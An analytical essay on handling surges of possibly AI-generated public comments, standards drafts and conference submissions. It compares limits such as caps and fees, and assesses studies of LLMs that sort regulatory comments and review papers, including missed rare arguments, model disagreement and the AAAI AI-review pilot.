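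Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a June 2026 Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering a different approach, using new systems to screen out comments that AI might have generated. Like the human check in H.R. 9643, such a filter could block honest people and miss comments submitted under stolen names. The South Coast district's plan for a secure portal comes closer to addressing the problem the district had.

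### Agreeing on the problem before reading drafts

John Levine told the IETF in February that arXiv already had categories open only to authors with a good record or a recommendation. The IETF could do the same only by giving up the principle that anyone may post a draft. Nottingham asked in Vienna about a milder change, "discounting drafts until we agree on the use cases" (the practical problems that a standard should solve).

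A group would first discuss a short description of the problem. Nobody would have to read the proposed solutions, however many there were, until the group agreed on the description. An operator with a real network fault could describe it in a paragraph without having to design a protocol. That could help some newcomers, since people who run networks often know more about what goes wrong than about how to write a standard.

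LLMs can also produce use cases, and can rewrite the introduction of any draft to fit whatever the group has agreed. The filter would work only if participants asked who has the problem and whether they would deploy a solution. It would also add a stage that requires rough consensus, so someone who wants to stop the work could object to the problem statement before anyone had proposed a solution. And engineers sometimes understand a problem only after trying to solve it. A group could reduce these drawbacks by setting a deadline for the first stage and allowing a draft to illustrate the problem.

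Requiring authors to present their drafts live would limit volume more firmly, because meeting time is fixed. A one-hour session with ten minutes per draft has room for six, and authors have to answer questions in front of the group. But whoever chooses the six will be tempted to favor people they know. Remote participation removes travel costs, but time zones and fast spoken English remain problems. A group could instead ask for a live discussion only when it is about to adopt a draft and participants doubt that the author understands it. The author could answer a few questions by video, with written follow-up for anyone who needs it.

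### Who bears each limit

| Measure | Someone who sends many careless submissions | A newcomer with one good submission |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each uploader | Limited, unless coauthors take turns | Unaffected |
| Cap on each author, including the harmonic quota | Limited, unless names are false | Unaffected, unless a coauthor has reached the cap |
| Fee with a waiver for single papers | Pays for every paper | Usually pays nothing |
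| Duty to review | Owes more reviews, but may write them carelessly | Owes a few, if qualified |
| Endorsement | Unlimited once endorsed | May be unable to submit |
| Peer review before posting | Stopped, for the kinds of paper covered | Delayed |
| Email confirmation | Can't use stolen addresses, but can invent others | Has one more step |
| Identity verification | Limited, if combined with a cap | Excluded if they lack documents or need anonymity |
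| Agreement on use cases first | Ignored until the group agrees | Helped if they know the problem first-hand |
| Live discussion | Limited by meeting time | Disadvantaged if they can't attend or follow it |

Caps and fees with waivers are the best options, but they work only where a venue can tell people apart. Under a cap of two, someone who can open ten accounts can make 20 submissions. NIH gets reliable identities from institutions, and a conference can ask authors to link their profiles to earlier papers. A docket or an open mailing list would have to introduce an identity check before it could enforce a cap, and most of the burden would fall on newcomers and people who need anonymity.

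## Using AI to read and sort submissions

An agency that can't cap comments still has to read them. At two minutes each, the 164,654 comments that OMB had posted on its grants rule by October would take one person nearly three working years. AI can do much of this reading in a day, but it can also miss a comment the agency had to answer. Failing to answer a comment can put a rule on hold. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court stayed an EPA rule because the agency had probably not adequately addressed a concern raised in comments.

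### From 20,000 comments to a response

Software has to extract text from attachments before it can sort many comments. Fan and Yao (2026) found in *Who Gets Heeded?* that 57% of 786,197 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consisted only of an attachment. A tool that read only the comment box would miss the content of these comments, including many of the detailed letters that organisations send as PDFs. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 92% of the attachments they sampled.

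Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments on a safety rule for foundries. One engineer sends a union's form letter supporting the rule, but adds a paragraph warning that the required exhaust fans would pull furnace fumes back into some older buildings. Nobody else mentions this. A typical system would handle the comments in six steps.

1. **Remove duplicates.** Software sets aside copies of the same letter. Exact copies contain nothing new, but the engineer's letter is only a near-copy. If the system keeps one representative letter from each campaign, the extra paragraph disappears.
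2. **Group similar comments.** The engineer's comment may end up among thousands about worker safety, most of which praise the rule.
3. **Extract distinct arguments.** An LLM lists the points in each group. It may reduce the warning about fumes to "safety concerns", or leave it out because only one person made it.
4. **Route arguments to experts.** The warning should go to someone who understands ventilation. If it goes to an economist by mistake, the economist can still pass it on.
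5. **Draft a response.** The LLM or an official writes a reply to each argument on the list.
6. **Check the draft against the originals.** Someone confirms that the response describes the comments correctly.

The agency is most likely to lose the engineer's argument in the third step, because everyone afterwards works from the list. The final check may not recover it. Tracing each sentence of the draft back to a comment will catch invented arguments but not missing ones. To find those, the checker has to start with the comments and look for each argument in the draft.

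Rare arguments are also easier to miss than accuracy figures suggest. If a system has a 90% chance of detecting an argument each time it appears, it will miss one in ten of the arguments that only one person makes, but only one in a thousand of those that three people make separately, provided its errors are independent.

Removing near-duplicates is the easiest step to make safer, since software can show staff only the words that differ from the template. Researchers often don't need this precaution. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) grouped comments by how much text they shared and used an LLM to extract claims only from representative comments in each group. That is reasonable for studying 42.3 million comments, but risky for an agency that must answer individual ones.

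### What agencies have tried

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The best-documented case is a pilot at the Office of Head Start, which runs a programme for young children from low-income families and had proposed a rule to improve the programme's quality. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the office, describes the pilot in its inventory of AI uses.

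According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an LLM tagged passages by topic, sentiment and intent, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Policy experts had chosen most of the topics. The LLM also drafted a summary for each topic, and HHS specialists reviewed the comments by topic and refined the summaries. The department retired the system in February 2024. Its inventory entry gives no accuracy figures and is marked "N/A" on whether the agency had made performance metrics available for internal review.

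This design kept specialists involved in the steps where they were most needed. How well it protected rare arguments would depend on whether the specialists read the comments themselves or mainly corrected the summaries. A specialist who knows the subject can easily notice an error in a summary, but not an omission.

Two later uses seem to involve more sorting. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. No accuracy figures for either tool are readily available.

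LLMs are fairly good at identifying whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal, but comments aren't votes. Officials can't use a tally of 12,000 for and 8,000 against to determine which of those 20,000 comments they have to answer.

### Four models read the same docket

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model affects what an agency would learn from a docket. They gave four LLMs 1,260 comments on a 2016 US Department of Agriculture proposal on which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. In the first part, each model stated the commenter's position and described the main argument in one or two words of its own. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the instructions. In the second part, the models had to choose from 17 categories that experts had drawn up for an earlier study of the docket.

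The researchers checked the answers against 150 comments that they had classified themselves.

| Model | Position correct, own labels | Position correct, expert categories | Argument correct, expert categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 93% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 91% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 92% | 41% |

An agency that tested these models only on identifying support and opposition would find them almost equally good. It might choose Mistral, which identified positions best of the four when it used its own labels but put most comments in the wrong category of argument. Routing comments by those categories would send more than half to the wrong expert.

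When the models used their own labels, all four agreed on the main argument in only 1.4% of comments. In 78%, they gave three or four different answers, even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings. Some of this disagreement is harmless. A convenience-store worker complained that the rule would make shops display fixed quantities of perishable food, which would spoil. One model labeled this "small store burden" and another "Inventory waste". Both labels are right, and an official who read either one would still need to read the comment.

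The expert categories raised full agreement to 30% and cut the share with three or four answers to 12%. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed disagreement without resolving it. They probably suppressed some and resolved some, since a shared list also stops models from using different words for the same thing. But a fixed list can hide arguments that the experts never saw. They based theirs on a random sample of 303 of the 1,260 comments, so an argument that appeared in only one comment had about a 76% chance of being left out of the sample.

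The researchers also had a person label 40 of the comments and then look at the models' labels. The person changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed an idea that no model had suggested in the first round. This is some evidence that people and models notice different things, though it comes from one reader, and nobody judged whether the new labels were better. The accuracy figures also depend on one reading of the 150 comments. Newer models might well choose the expected category more often, but a comment that makes three arguments would still get only one label.

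### Whose points the models raise

Spangher and colleagues' dataset covers 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026 and links comments to the provisions they discuss and to agencies' responses. For their benchmark, DOCKETBench, they gave LLMs a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with what people had told the agency.

Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a real comment. The models' criticisms of proposals were broad and had fewer citations, specific details and arguments from personal experience than human comments. Most models' points also overlapped more with some groups' claims than with others'. They covered up to 68% of the government's claims but as little as 26% of labour unions'. Asking a model to take on a persona did not remove the skew.

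A point that matches no comment may still be a good one, so the low match rate doesn't mean the other 70% or more was worthless. The benchmark tests what models write about a rule, not how they read other people's comments, and a model that would never produce a union's objection may still summarise it well. The result is a clear reason not to use an LLM to predict what the public will say, but it only gives grounds for suspicion about LLM summaries.

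Direct evidence on whether models treat commenters unequally is lacking. Researchers could get it by writing the same argument as a lawyer would and as a warehouse worker might, then placing each version in a separate copy of a docket. If the lawyer's version reached the final list more often, the model would be favouring style over content. Unequal treatment matters because agencies use what commenters tell them. Spangher and colleagues estimate that agencies adopted the wording of 11% of the matched comments on provisions they modified, and of 26% of those on provisions they added.

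Inequality can also begin before anyone reads a comment. Fan and Yao examined 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, using AI to split the rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match them with 70,075 comments. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 52% of the others. But among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the EPA may just revise more in the rules that attract comments. It revised obligations that at least one commenter opposed about as often as those that at least one supported (62% and 68%).

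Organisations and individuals also seemed to take part in different kinds of rulemaking. Among 116 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA changed, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those with only editorial changes and 57% of those with substantive ones. The pattern wasn't clear within individual rulemakings, though overall it looks like the opposite of corporate capture. Fan and Yao guessed which commenters were organisations from the titles of comments, and a stricter method halved the share of comments from organisations. They conclude that the main inequality is in who can find and contest an obligation. If so, a fairer reading tool would leave much of that inequality in place.

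The two authors judged samples without seeing the software's answers, and 95% of the obligations it had extracted were real. That figure doesn't measure how many obligations the software missed. Its matches between comments and obligations also agreed closely with the authors' own. But comparing how similar the old and new text were could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Changing "30 days" to "90 days", for example, barely alters a sentence but may decide whether a small firm can comply.

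### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its organisers added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). They labelled these reviews as AI-written, left scores out of them, and kept all the human reviewers. The ICLR 2025 system, by contrast, commented on human reviews.

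The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticised the draft and revised it. People inspected a first batch and any problems that an automatic check flagged. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

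In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

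The survey was voluntary and drew only 575 responses from authors about the AI reviews, so authors' responses cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers and organisers did. Among reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Since every paper got an AI review, the pilot can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

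Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers in which an LLM had planted 783 weaknesses. The table shows the share found by a single prompt, by the stage responsible for that kind of weakness, and by the final review.

| Planted weakness | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
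| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The final review found 64% of the weaknesses overall, so authors can't treat a clean AI review as proof that a paper is sound. The last row shows the same kind of loss as the foundry example. The system found some problems with significance but left them out when it combined its notes into one review. The test didn't count false alarms, and another LLM judged whether each review had found the weakness.

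### Checking soundness and judging importance

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) may suit AI checking better than a conference does. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper should be accepted if convincing evidence supports its claims and at least some readers would be interested, even if its contribution is modest. Reviewers therefore have less need to rank papers by importance, which was the subject of the most common complaint about AAAI's AI reviews.

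TMLR has begun using LLMs to detect flaws in submissions, according to Kim and colleagues. The journal's published guidelines don't describe how this works, but they require human reviewers to read the paper and form their own opinion. Reviewers may use an LLM for tasks such as finding a definition or polishing their prose.

TMLR needs help handling its submissions. Jessica Hullman (2026) wrote in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the journal used to get 500 submissions in about 60 days and now gets that many in 19. It normally assigns three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers a year to each reviewer. If every submission went to review, it would need about 4,800 reviewers instead of 1,500.

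Hullman distinguishes checks on integrity, such as looking for invented references or missing code, from checks meant to measure quality, such as whether a result is statistically significant. A paper that fails an integrity check has a clear problem, though passing doesn't make it good. Measures of quality are more contentious, because authors will work towards whatever scores well. A field might get more robustness tests and less theory, even if the software only advises human reviewers. Hullman doesn't think any check can be immune to this, and wants developers to state what they assume a check shows about a paper's quality.

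Studies of AI reviewers mostly support keeping people in charge of judging importance. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) used an open-weight model to predict the decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers. The model was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because their own scores had influenced the decisions, and it assumes that the decisions were correct. The system was good at checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions.

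*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Such a review would help editors who can check its criticisms quickly, but others might reject a good paper because of an incorrect criticism.

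*AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work* proposes that authors use such tools before they submit, arguing that they are often in the best position to check. They know the paper and can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. Some evidence suggests that they act on the advice. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment with 31,020 manuscripts in which AI feedback raised the share that authors revised within a month by 12.55% relative to a control group. This doesn't show that the revisions improved the papers, but giving authors AI feedback takes no time from reviewers.

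### The duty to reason and the duty to listen

American agencies must engage in reasoned decision-making, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules because of how agencies had used AI. One difficulty is that nobody can fully explain how most current AI systems reach a conclusion. Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) adds that an LLM may draw on false information from outside the record, and that checking its work properly could take longer than having experts do the job.

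The point about explanation seems weaker than the one about omissions. Courts review the reasons an agency gives, and no official can fully explain why they noticed one comment and not another. Officials have also long relied on other people's summaries. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. The case concerned a formal hearing, and the Court had people in mind, so it doesn't settle whether software can do the sifting. But an agency that used AI to sort comments would have a reasonable defence if it read the important ones and answered them well. If it missed a significant comment, it would be open to legal challenge whether software or a person had done the reading.

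Courts may first have to find out how agencies are using AI, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is also trying to learn in its current inquiry. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education to make it disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking, including to review and answer comments.

A second objection is that commenters are entitled to have a person consider what they say. Skerry quotes the legal writer Tara Aida, who worries that the law treats written text as a sign of intellectual engagement at a time when LLMs have made reading, summarising and drafting easy. If an LLM can draft a 200-page response to comments overnight, the response loses much of the signalling value that Stephenson described, and a judge has to look for other evidence of effort, such as changes to the rule or replies that address the details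 of an objection.

Defenders of AI can reply that not every comment gets much consideration now. An official reading their 900th form letter of the week is hardly paying attention, and software that removes the copies could free a morning for reading an engineer's original comment. Whether commenters benefit depends on how the agency uses that time. If it cuts staff because the software is faster, commenters lose human readers and get nothing in return.

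### When similar models write and read

If commenters and agencies use similar models, the agency's model may miss the same things as the commenters' models. AI-written comments will plausibly fit neatly into the categories a similar model uses, while an unusual comment written by a person won't. Skerry warns instead that an agency's LLM will get worse at analysis as it takes in derivative comments. That is less plausible because reading a comment doesn't change the model, though it would be a risk if developers trained the model on those comments.

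Evidence from peer review suggests that AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers agreed excessively, both on the same paper and across different papers. Three AI reviews would therefore add much less than three human ones.

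This seems to conflict with the food-assistance docket, where four models rarely agreed, but the tasks were different. Models can easily disagree when they must choose one main argument from a comment that makes several, whereas their lists of a paper's faults can partly overlap. Even among AI reviewers, most criticisms didn't overlap, so using two different models can still help an agency find more arguments, though it shouldn't count their agreement as two independent opinions.

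Some authors and commenters will try to manipulate AI systems that read submissions, so venues should test how well a system resists this before relying on it.

### What to delegate

The evidence supports using AI for work whose results people can check quickly. Software can remove exact copies, highlight additions to form letters and list references that may not exist. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* accepts AI for such tasks but opposes AI-written reviews. ICML's reviewers were similarly more comfortable with LLMs polishing text than judging papers.

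Grouping and routing are also reasonable uses if staff can see the original comment and correct its label. Given error rates like those in the table of four models, an agency should allow several labels per comment and have someone read the comments that fit no label. An LLM can draft replies to common arguments that experts have already answered, because an official who knows the answer will spot a bad draft.

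Extracting the points made in submissions is the most tempting step to delegate to AI and the least safe. An LLM is valuable as an additional reader that finds points people missed, but the published results don't justify making it the only reader. They also don't justify letting AI dismiss a comment as insignificant, judge whether a paper is important, or decide what a rule should say.

Random checks of the comments that software sets aside can miss rare arguments. If staff read 300 of these comments and found no missed arguments, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contained one. Among 19,000 comments, that could still be nearly 190. An agency could better protect arguments that appear only once by running two different models and having a person read every comment in which either finds something new. If each model missed 10% of such arguments independently, together they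 would miss 1%. The real figure would be higher because their errors overlap. Staff would also have more false alarms to read than with one model.

Agencies could measure that figure by adding known objections to old dockets, much as AAAI planted weaknesses in papers. One obvious test is whether a tool given the docket from *Ohio v. EPA* lists the objection that the agency failed to answer. But most LLMs' training data probably includes discussion of the case, so the agency would also need to test objections that no well-known ruling has discussed.
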